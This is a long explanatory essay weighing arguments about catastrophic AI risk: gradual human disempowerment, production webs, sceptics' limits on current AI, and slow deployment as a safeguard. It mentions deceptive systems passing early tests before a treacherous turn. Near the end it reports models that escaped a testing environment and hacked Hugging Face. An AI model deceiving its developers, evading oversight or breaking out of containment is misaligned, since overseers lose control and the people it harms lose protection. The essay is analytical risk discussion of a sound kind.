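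If AI takes over this work, the deliberate controls also weaken. Strikes and boycotts have little effect on a company that has no human workers and sells mostly to machines.

Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI because a competitor already has. Companies in other industries do the same, and wages fall as a share of national income. To prevent poverty, the government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income.

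This remedy works, but it makes the government less dependent on its citizens' taxes and citizens more dependent on its payments. Suppose taxes on wages once supplied 70 of every 100 dollars the government collected. A general strike that halved those taxes would have cost the government 35 dollars. If taxes on wages now supply only 10 dollars, the same strike would cost it 5.

AI companies have gained the influence that workers lost. They lobby against rules that require companies to employ people, and pay for advertising to make automation more popular. The government also replaces some of its own officials and police with AI, so it has less to fear from protests. With fewer rules requiring human staff, companies replace more workers, wages fall further, and the government depends even more on taxing AI. Nobody has to plan this outcome, because at each step people are responding to competition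 or solving a real problem.

At the end of the loop, people might still live comfortably but have little say over what the economy produces or where society is going, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The early stages might look successful. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that the process had stopped, just as a falling crash rate wouldn't rule out Bostrom's pivot.

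Parts of this argument appeared earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues cite. In it, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make society better at getting what it can measure. A hospital, for instance, can measure waiting times more easily than health, so a system rewarded for short queues might turn away the patients who take longest to treat. Christiano thought many such failures could produce a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He also thought training might produce systems that try to expand their own influence, which could later cause sudden breakdowns.

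Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described a "production web" in 2021 and returned to the idea with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2023. In this scenario, companies automate their decisions to work faster, and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are quicker. Eventually the companies can supply one another with everything they need, so they have no commercial reason to protect people, and their activities become harmful. In 2024 Critch put the chance that humanity would gradually hand over control in this way and die out at 50%, on top of other risks from AI. That figure is his own judgement, and he didn't derive it from a model.

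**Would people stop it?** Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the problem and used one institution to correct another, the correction could move the problem elsewhere. The citizens' income, for example, protects people from the market by making them dependent on the state. A country that limited AI by law might fall behind countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures and regular measurement of how much influence people still have. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

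Kulveit and colleagues' best real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes and so can more easily ignore their citizens. The comparison suggests that states tend to do this when they don't rely on taxes, but not that they inevitably will. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. However, Norway still taxes wages and needs its workers, so it hasn't undergone the full change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

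Voters would also be most powerful at the beginning of the loop, when governments still needed them, and could use that power to write protections into a constitution. These protections would be more likely to work than laws passed later, but judges and officials would have to enforce them, and AI might eventually replace many of those people too.

### What survives if AI stays narrow

Kulveit and colleagues write about incremental progress, which means progress in small steps. Such progress isn't limited to narrow AI, because a series of small steps can lead to general AI, and their argument assumes that it does.

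Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI being more general than earlier machines. They expect it to compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work, including the new jobs that automation creates. Past technology took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. A calculator could do a sum, but a person still had to decide which sum to do. If AI stays narrow, it is more like the loom and the calculator, and the argument's main conclusion doesn't follow.

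Many narrow systems, with one for insurance claims, another for contracts and so on, would not have the same effect if people still did some of the essential work. Suppose that such systems did 95 of every 100 tasks in an economy that couldn't run without the other five. The people who did those five could still stop production, so companies and governments would still need their cooperation. Everyone else would have lost their bargaining power. This would be a serious shift of power from most people to a few, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

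Some parts of the argument about states are stronger. A government needs fewer informers if cameras can recognise faces, and fewer analysts if software can search messages. These narrow systems weaken an old limit on repression, the need to persuade many people to carry it out. They don't remove it, because people still have to maintain the cameras and make the arrests.

Recommendation systems likewise influence which ideas spread, even though recommending is all they can do. However, culture still depends on people as long as they are its audience and create most of it.

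Critch's production web could not exist with only narrow AI, because companies can't supply one another with everything they need unless machines can do every necessary job. Critch's estimate also concerns the period after AGI arrives. Christiano's point about measurement applies to narrow AI too, since a narrow system can pursue a badly chosen target. His worry about systems that seek influence is harder to apply to software that can only sort loan applications.

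Narrow systems are enough for the insecure devices, personalised propaganda and surveillance in Kasirzadeh's scenario. But unemployment stays so high in her 2040 partly because AI also does the maintenance and creative work that might have provided new jobs, and that requires something much closer to general AI. Without it, the economic part of her scenario would be weaker. The pathways in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen would change little if AI stayed narrow, because they were about current and near-term systems from the start.

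### What would make the outcome permanent

An existential catastrophe, unlike other catastrophes, has to be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that many accounts of AI risk go from severe harm to permanent ruin without explaining why the harm would be permanent. They say such an account should name a specific permanent outcome and explain why neither safeguards nor attempts at recovery would prevent it.

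They consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence. They also separate outcomes that follow a large catastrophe from those that don't:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Here *E* is any of the permanent outcomes, *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if *C* happens. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate these probabilities. As an illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a 95% chance of avoiding every permanent outcome after it, and a 1% chance that a permanent outcome happens without a catastrophe. The total existential risk is then 0.5% + 1%, or 1.5%.

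The collapse Kasirzadeh describes belongs in the first part of the sum, and gradual disempowerment belongs in the second. The formula also helps in weighing different kinds of evidence. For example, showing that AI could black out a continent would be a reason to raise P(*C*), but it would not establish how likely people were to recover.

Extinction is the hardest outcome to explain by accumulated harms, because people live all over the world and some depend much less than others on power grids and banks. An account of failing institutions would also have to explain what killed everyone, and Kasirzadeh's scenario goes only as far as widespread war.

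A collapse would be permanent only if survivors could never rebuild. Fifty years without recovery wouldn't prove that a collapse was permanent, because recovery might take a hundred. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites earlier researchers who considered a permanent collapse possible but extremely unlikely.

Kasirzadeh accepts that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that the modern world is far more connected. She points out that COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most of the disruption was temporary, and the same global connections helped to distribute vaccines. It is therefore easier to argue that accumulating risks could lead to catastrophe than that they could lead to existential catastrophe.

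People can also lose something important without losing control of their future. The 2023 Scientific American essay *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* argues that people will get worse at making judgments as they leave more of them to algorithms, but that humanity will survive. Part of its argument, that AI couldn't plan the steps towards a complicated goal, is out of date now that AI agents carry out long tasks. Its distinction between a worse life and the end of humanity still holds. For Kulveit and colleagues, however, survival doesn't rule out catastrophe, because people could be alive and comfortable but have permanently lost control of their future.

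Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this would be an existential catastrophe, but they point out that people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change their minds. Handing over decisions leads to a permanent loss of control only if people have no realistic way to take those decisions back.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several possible obstacles to a reversal. AI might write laws that people couldn't understand without its help. A country that gave work back to people might lose out to its rivals. An automated police force might detect protests and stop them before they grew. The first two would make a reversal difficult and expensive, but a determined government could simplify its laws, and rival countries could agree to act together.

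Automated force is the most serious obstacle to taking back control, because it could be used against people who had already decided to do so. How permanent this obstacle would be depends again on how general AI becomes. Machines run by narrow AI would need human mechanics, suppliers and commanders, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. If AI could do those jobs too, people could no longer stop the machines by refusing.

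## The argument that current techniques are too limited

Bostrom's scenario requires developers to build a general AI, and gradual disempowerment requires machines that can do nearly every job. Some researchers think the techniques behind today's AI can't produce either. In their view, a robotaxi company that doubles its fleet is no closer to general AI.

### The first-step fallacy

The argument goes back to early work on machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that computers could not translate well without human help. His best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen. A human reader picks the playpen without thinking, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing tool. A computer would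 have to know the sizes of ordinary things and countless other facts that no dictionary contains.

The logician Bar-Hillel named the first-step fallacy. He complained that when AI researchers got a computer to do something for the first time, they treated the rest as routine engineering. He thought getting from nothing to a poor performance was a much smaller step than getting from a poor performance to a good one.

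Bar-Hillel had accused researchers of underestimating the distance to their goal, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that their methods could reach it at all. He argued that a first step counts as progress only if there is reason to think that more steps of the same kind will reach the goal. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the researchers' claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer, and a taller tree would bring it closer still, but it can't reach the moon by climbing trees.

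Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied this to modern AI in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The paper describes four fallacies that lead to overconfident predictions. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Journalists and companies had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards something more general. Mitchell thinks people who see a machine do one amazing thing too readily assume that the whole field has advanced by the same amount.

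A conclusion can be true even if the inference behind it is bad. Someone could have compared the first gliders to the monkey, but glider builders learned things about wings and steering that they later needed for powered aircraft. Whether a robotaxi is more like the monkey or the glider depends on what its techniques lack and whether developing those techniques further could supply it.

### What current systems lack

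Learning systems can do badly in situations that are rare or absent in their training data. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes an example that Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for 50 years, encountered outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A FedEx truck was standing on a steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its lift gate when an empty Waymo came down the hill and started to squeeze past. Brooks thinks the car could have injured the truck's driver, whom it had not detected. He walked straight at the car until it backed away, and had to do this twice more. Eventually the car turned and drove back up the hill, and Brooks infers that a remote agent had directed it.

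More driving is a slow way to record rare situations. Suppose there are a million kinds of rare situation, and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles on average. It will meet a rare situation of some kind about every 1,000 miles. But after 100 million miles, the company will have recorded only about 10% of the kinds, and after 200 million, about 18%. Simulation can add more, but engineers may not think to simulate a truck like the one on Brooks's street. Sceptics conclude that data alone won't produce a car that can drive anywhere without help. They are even more doubtful about general AI, because human work as a whole contains far more kinds of rare situation than driving does.

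People also meet situations they have never seen before, but they have common sense. Brooks says any human driver would have worked out that the truck was going to leave uphill, not backwards down the slope, and would have turned round. Mitchell describes common sense as vast knowledge of the world and the ability to use it to predict what will happen and decide what to do. She thinks it may rest on what infants already know about space, time, objects and other people. In 2021 she wrote that nobody knew how to give machines common sense. Dreyfus had already called it the unexpected obstacle on the supposed path to general AI.

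A system can also fail when familiar things change. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, used to stop its San Francisco service at any hint of fog, which is common there. Mitchell attributes much of this brittleness to shortcut learning, in which a system picks up a pattern that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. If systems learn this way, good performance in one setting is little evidence that they will perform well in another, and their skills won't transfer to new tasks as a general AI's would have to.

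The San Francisco power cut shows that a change of scale can cause trouble even when the software recognises the situation. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got past more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The surge of requests to remote staff came from a rule that Waymo had made when its fleet was small and that had worked in smaller power cuts. The main fault lay in how Waymo organised its service, so the incident is weaker evidence about learning systems than the fog or the truck.

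The fourth gap concerns cause and effect. Suppose a company trains a system to copy human drivers, using recordings that show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system could score well on every recording by learning to brake when the light is on. On the road it would never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A system that had learned that braking causes the light would not make this mistake. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that AI needs a model of the world that predicts the results of actions, and that learning to predict text won't provide one. Without such a model, an AI would struggle to predict the results of actions that nobody had tried. This would hinder a treacherous turn, which requires an AI to plan how to evade its makers' control.

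Robotaxi companies get around these gaps by mapping streets in advance, limiting where the cars go and keeping staff on call to help. These workarounds are perhaps the best reason to compare the companies' success with the monkey's climb. Nobody can map every intellectual task in advance, and a person who had to help a general AI with every unfamiliar problem would be doing much of its thinking. A good taxi service may therefore show only that engineers can make a limited technique useful in a well-prepared area.

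### Barriers that later systems passed

The sceptics' record is mixed. Mitchell herself lists translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that have proved relatively easy for machines. Either translation needs less common sense than Bar-Hillel thought, or neural networks, which learn from examples, have learned some from text. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, recounts that Dreyfus thought chess and Go were only partly within the reach of traditional AI. Computers now beat the best players at both. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Engineers have since built robots that play it.

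Dreyfus could answer that he was judging programs that followed explicit rules, and that the later successes in translation and Go came from neural networks. On this reading, he was right about the techniques researchers were using in the 1960s. But this offers little reassurance about the future, because researchers can change techniques, and the next one may not have the same limits.

GPT-3 is a harder case for Mitchell because it was not built for one task. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to her in 2021 that it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, given its few-shot learning. Few-shot learning is the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples in the user's request, without further training. For example, if a user wrote three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would translate the fourth.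 The same model could sort film reviews into positive and negative after seeing a few labelled examples.

Mitchell had argued that a machine that had really learned something could use it in different contexts, and that researchers still hadn't achieved this. Few-shot learning is at least a limited form of that ability. Ngo agreed with her that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the computer game StarCraft, and tasks with little data.

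Mitchell could say that GPT-3 found statistical patterns in text without understanding any of it. She warns against what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics, names that credit a program with a human ability. For example, a program may pass a "reading comprehension" test by using shortcuts that involve no comprehension. Her warning is a good reason to check what a test measures, but it matters less to the question of catastrophe, which depends on what a system can do, whether or not it understands what it is doing.

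Ngo's reply also doesn't apply to robotaxis, whose driving software can't learn to sort film reviews from three examples, even after a million miles. The first-step fallacy is therefore still a good objection to treating driving software as an early general AI, but a weaker one to foundation models. For those, the systems released since GPT-3 are better evidence.

### The record of self-driving forecasts

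Sceptics often use self-driving cars to show how badly experts can misjudge progress. Mitchell begins with forecasts for 2020. A *Guardian* headline in 2015 said readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. *Business Insider* predicted in 2016 that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million within a year. In October 2026, Waymo's whole fleet was about 4,000 cars, or one for every 2,500 that *Business Insider* had predicted for 2020.

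Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions by industry executives, which he first collected in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those has come true.

Companies did deliver robotaxis, but later and on a smaller scale than promised. Cruise was the first to offer a regular service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a person whom another car had just hit. Its owner, General Motors, suspended the service that year and disbanded it in December 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. This was premature because Waymo was already building a lasting service in the same city as Cruise, and it added Austin and Atlanta in 2025.

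Brooks also made his own predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every January since. Most give the earliest year in which he thought something could happen.

| Prediction | Not before | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Cruise seemed to offer this in 2023, but with remote staff |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote staff |
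| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo ran in five cities and planned five more for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis on all streets in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

He was much closer than the executives, but the second row counts somewhat against him. He accepts that Waymo's service, which arrived eight years before his earliest date, looks and feels like what he had predicted. He doesn't count his prediction as a clear miss, because people had expected cars that needed no human help, and because Waymo's cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. He reports a common belief that remote staff help every few miles, though the companies don't publish the figure.

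This is a fair complaint about the executives, who had promised cars that drove themselves. But if any remote help disqualifies a service, Waymo could carry passengers in every American city without meeting the prediction. Brooks's newer forecast is easier to test. He expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis are profitable, and therefore whether they survive.

He also wrote in January 2026 that only Waymo and Zoox mattered in the United States, and that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. Tesla's registrations in Texas have since risen steeply. He may have dismissed the company too soon, although a registration doesn't show how well a car drives or who is supervising it.

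The missed deadlines show that people underestimated the difficulty of driving, but the work still led to a useful service. It is also unclear how far the lesson extends beyond driving. Mitchell's second fallacy is the belief that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Walking down a crowded pavement is easy for people and very hard for a robot, while chess is the other way round. The psychologist Gary Marcus similarly considered charades much harder for AI than Go, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

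If that is right, driving is one of the harder tasks for machines, and slow progress there is a poor guide to progress in abstract work. Ngo argued in his reply to Mitchell that if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might too. One objection is that chess has a finite board and fixed rules, while mathematics and physics are open-ended. But an AI could drive worse than a taxi driver and still be good enough at scientific research or computer hacking to be dangerous.

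### Whether more of the same would be enough

Developers have improved language models largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. Brooks doubts that scaling will fix their main fault, which is that they produce text that sounds like an answer but may not be true. He says this happens because a language model learns which word is likely to come next. When he asked ChatGPT for help with programming, it gave him detailed instructions that used nonexistent Apple software functions with plausible names.

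Brooks credits newer coding assistants with "real progress", which he attributes to specialisation and tighter control over what the models can do. He predicts that over the decade to 2036, useful language models will have a lot of machinery around them "to keep them boxed in". He thinks more training won't necessarily make them better.

Many researchers shared such doubts when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed them for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling current approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as being about large language models. The difference matters because someone could give up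 on language models and still expect another existing method to succeed.

About 67% of the survey's 475 respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies, and 53% were in North America. People who train the largest models were therefore probably a small minority. They may know more about what scaling can do, but they also have more reason to be optimistic about it. The Decoder reports that the 24 researchers on the accompanying panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and identified weaknesses in long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning. The survey and the panel's work both came before most of the general AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

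The question also doesn't cover how soon researchers expected AGI. A researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI within three years could answer "very unlikely", and so could one who thought AGI was a century away. The 76% is good evidence that many researchers thought something was missing, but not of how long they thought it would take to find.

### Whether limited AI is safe

Some sceptics who think general AI is far off still expect AI to be capable of killing a great many people. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that human extinction through a superintelligent AI is extremely unlikely and that preventing it shouldn't be a global priority. But they also say that AI could accidentally cause millions of deaths, for example if a government built it into an automatic nuclear strike system, and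 that "flawed, not-so-intelligent" systems are more likely to do this than superintelligent ones. They give the example of the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which needs no intelligence because it sets off its bombs whenever certain conditions are met.

Millions of deaths would be a catastrophe, so the argument from limits can't by itself show that narrow AI won't lead to one. The gaps in current systems can add to the danger. A missile-warning program might misread a kind of radar reflection that was missing from its training data, and it would lack the common sense needed to catch the error. A robotaxi with the same weaknesses can do far less damage, because it controls only a car. Someone who thinks AI is unreliable has good reason to agree with Brooks that it should be boxed in, and to worry when institutions fail to do that.

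These limits are more reassuring about the risk of extinction. Richards and colleagues point out that AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips, run power stations and build data centres. A superintelligent AI would presumably recognise this and want to keep people alive. To do without people, it would need a fully automated economy, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Brooks likewise expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036. Richards and colleagues call each major stage of automation a checkpoint, at which people could notice the danger and step in.

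This protection works only if the AI understands what it depends on and plans accordingly, which a flawed system in charge of missiles would not do. An AI might also get around it by persuading people to build or deploy things on its behalf. To counter this, Richards and colleagues recommend teaching people to resist manipulation, much as companies train staff to recognise fraudulent emails. That should help against today's scams, but they offer no evidence that it would work against an AI far more persuasive than any human.

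Mitchell has a different reason to doubt scenarios such as Bostrom's paperclip maker and Stuart Russell's climate-control system, which restores the atmosphere by eliminating humanity. She argues that both assume a machine that is brilliant at planning but lacks basic common sense. Human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, a sense of self and an everyday understanding of the world, and she sees no evidence that anyone could separate it from them.

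Ngo accepts that early writers were wrong to picture AI as purely rational, and he finds it plausible that advanced AI will have common sense and even emotions. But he points out that sociopaths have these traits too, and nobody would want them to have superhuman intelligence. Common sense would let Russell's climate system understand that people don't want to die, but it would not make the system care. If current AI mainly lacks common sense, a developer who supplied it would also remove the main obstacle to general AI.

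## The argument that slow deployment is a safeguard

The argument from limits would be much weaker if a developer built a general AI tomorrow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold a position that depends less on what AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society as those did, but over decades, which would give people time to find and fix problems.

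### From an invention to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new technique to its effects on society into four stages. Invention produces a new AI method, such as large language models. Innovation produces products that use the method. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to firms, habits and laws. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the four stages with language models, a code editor built on them, individuals who use the editor to make simple apps, and a society where software is highly personalised.

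A stage can be slow even when the one before it was fast. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little to raise productivity. Factory owners did not gain much from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

On this view, the benefits and risks of AI both come from its use, so people can step in at many points between a new capability and any harm. The speed of deployment therefore matters more than the speed of invention. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

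Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI spreads most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most of these still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution makes sense. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. The tool reached hospitals with this fault, which also shows a limit of slow deployment as a safeguard.

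### Why driving took two decades

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in AI methods as a ladder of generality, where each rung reduces the work a programmer must do to get a computer to perform a new task. Ordinary software requires someone to write the logic for each task, while machine learning only requires someone to collect examples. Large language models have made it easy to build a translation program. But the top rung may not be a general AI that can do everything without any product development.

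They accept that the ladder has worked this way for translation and games, but not for tasks where errors have serious consequences and simulation is hard. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and the better data from that driving improved the software. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

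This limit can be strong. Suppose a company's first car has a serious crash every 10,000 miles, the company will accept five serious crashes per round of driving, and each round's data make the car ten times safer.

| Round | Miles per serious crash | Miles the company can drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 5 million |
| 4 | 10 million | 50 million |
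| 5 | 100 million | 500 million |

If the company had driven 500 million miles in the first round, it would have had 50,000 serious crashes. AlphaZero can lose any number of games without hurting anyone, so more computers speed up its learning in a way they can't speed up the company's.

The loop is a safeguard because it limits the number of cars on the road while they are still dangerous. This works only if the worst possible outcome of each round is tolerable. A company can plan for five crashes, but not in the same way for a fault that might kill thousands of people the first time it appears.

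In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander questions whether the loop has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. He attributes their speed to data efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each experience, and sees no reason why AI should never match people. Better data efficiency would shorten the learning, but the company would still have to show that its car was safe. Societies license teenagers after a short test partly because they have a century of experience with human drivers, but they have no such experience with a new kind of AI.

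### Accidents and misalignment

A company under pressure from rivals might deploy AI before it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such races are common and that governments know how to stop them. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and early airlines all cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They also argue that safety has helped robotaxi companies succeed. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and shut down, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are too few to prove the point, and Tesla, which they also call aggressive, has since expanded quickly in Texas.

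Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. People can usually tell which product was responsible when a car hits someone, but it is much harder to tell whether a recommendation algorithm has damaged a country's politics, and regulators have been slow to act. Slow deployment therefore protects least against the kind of harm Kasirzadeh describes, where many small effects build up without an obvious cause. Narayanan and Kapoor take such harms seriously but think they are unlikely to be existential.

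They are more doubtful about catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does great damage by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so they wouldn't give such work to a system without common sense.

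Bostrom fears almost the same process. He expects a deceptive system to pass the early jobs, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect those jobs to filter out dangerous systems. They call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can help catch it by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI.

They also want defences that work when an AI's goals are bad. These include giving the AI only the access it needs for its job, making it default to a safe state when it malfunctions, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. They don't want a person to approve every action, because, as Sotala also warned, approval soon becomes a formality.

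Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Research might settle the question of misalignment too, but an unresolved risk can still be large enough to prepare for. And unlike an asteroid's course, AI changes while researchers study it, because developers keep building new systems.

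Their argument also has gaps that they acknowledge. It leaves out military AI, and they accept that if one company's AI controlled almost every consumer device, its failure could be catastrophic before the market could punish the company.

### Resilience

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They prefer this to nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can have powerful AI. They argue that the techniques are already widely known, that training costs keep falling, and that if a few models ran everything, a flaw in one would expose every product built on it.

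Many of their proposals, including early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help regardless of who is right about AI. Others involve a trade-off. For example, they cautiously support open releases, which let anyone download and run a model, because these spread power and help defenders, but they admit that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

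An incident in July 2026 gave some support to their point about defenders. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) describes OpenAI's announcement that two of its models had escaped an internal testing environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face couldn't use models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones.

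In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change jobs slowly, but thinks its dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), pointing out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore offers little protection against deliberate misuse, and their argument about that risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability.

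Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders used them well because they had deeper access to their own systems. But the transition to the internet was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan think schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

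They also say that American governments have invested too little in resilience. By May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support. Slow deployment is little protection if nobody uses the extra time to prepare.

### Releasing AI in steps

AI companies also defend gradual deployment. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, so that people could study possible misuse before the full version came out. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) extended the idea to general AI, arguing that a series of increasingly capable releases would give people and institutions time to adapt and let the company learn from its mistakes while the stakes were still low.

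The companies that release AI in steps set the pace themselves, and they earn money from each step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect habits, institutions and regulation to slow the use of AI whatever pace the companies choose.

Early releases have revealed faults that developers missed. The first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved wildly in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected users to talk to it for more than a few turns. Users discovered the fault quickly, and the harm was small.

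Effects that take longer to appear require longer gaps between releases. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations on 3 September 2026, it planned to offer the model to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A few days may be enough to find a fault like Bing's, but not to learn how a model changes the way people work or vote.

The attack on Hugging Face raised a different problem. One of the models involved had never been released, so the public had no chance to learn from a small first step. OpenAI promised a technical report on what it had learned and published it in August, but outsiders can't count on getting a report every time. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty to report such incidents has important limitations and that American state laws may be poorly equipped to handle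 these incidents.

The incident is also hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI and not when they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a model with tools and a route to the internet already counts as deployed, and that stricter limits on its access might have prevented the incident. This is reasonable, but it means deployment can begin inside a laboratory, before customers or regulators have seen the product.

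### How quickly people are adopting AI

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in about March 2031. It may get there sooner, because new technologies often spread faster after a slow start, but so far the figures look more like gradual adoption than a sudden transformation.

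ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users in about two months, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment isn't diffusion, because a company can offer a product to everyone long before people change how they work. They also argued that growth had slowed sharply after the initial surge, with the number of users only doubling over the next year, but the October 2025 figure weakens that point.

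The argument has better evidence on how much people use AI. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

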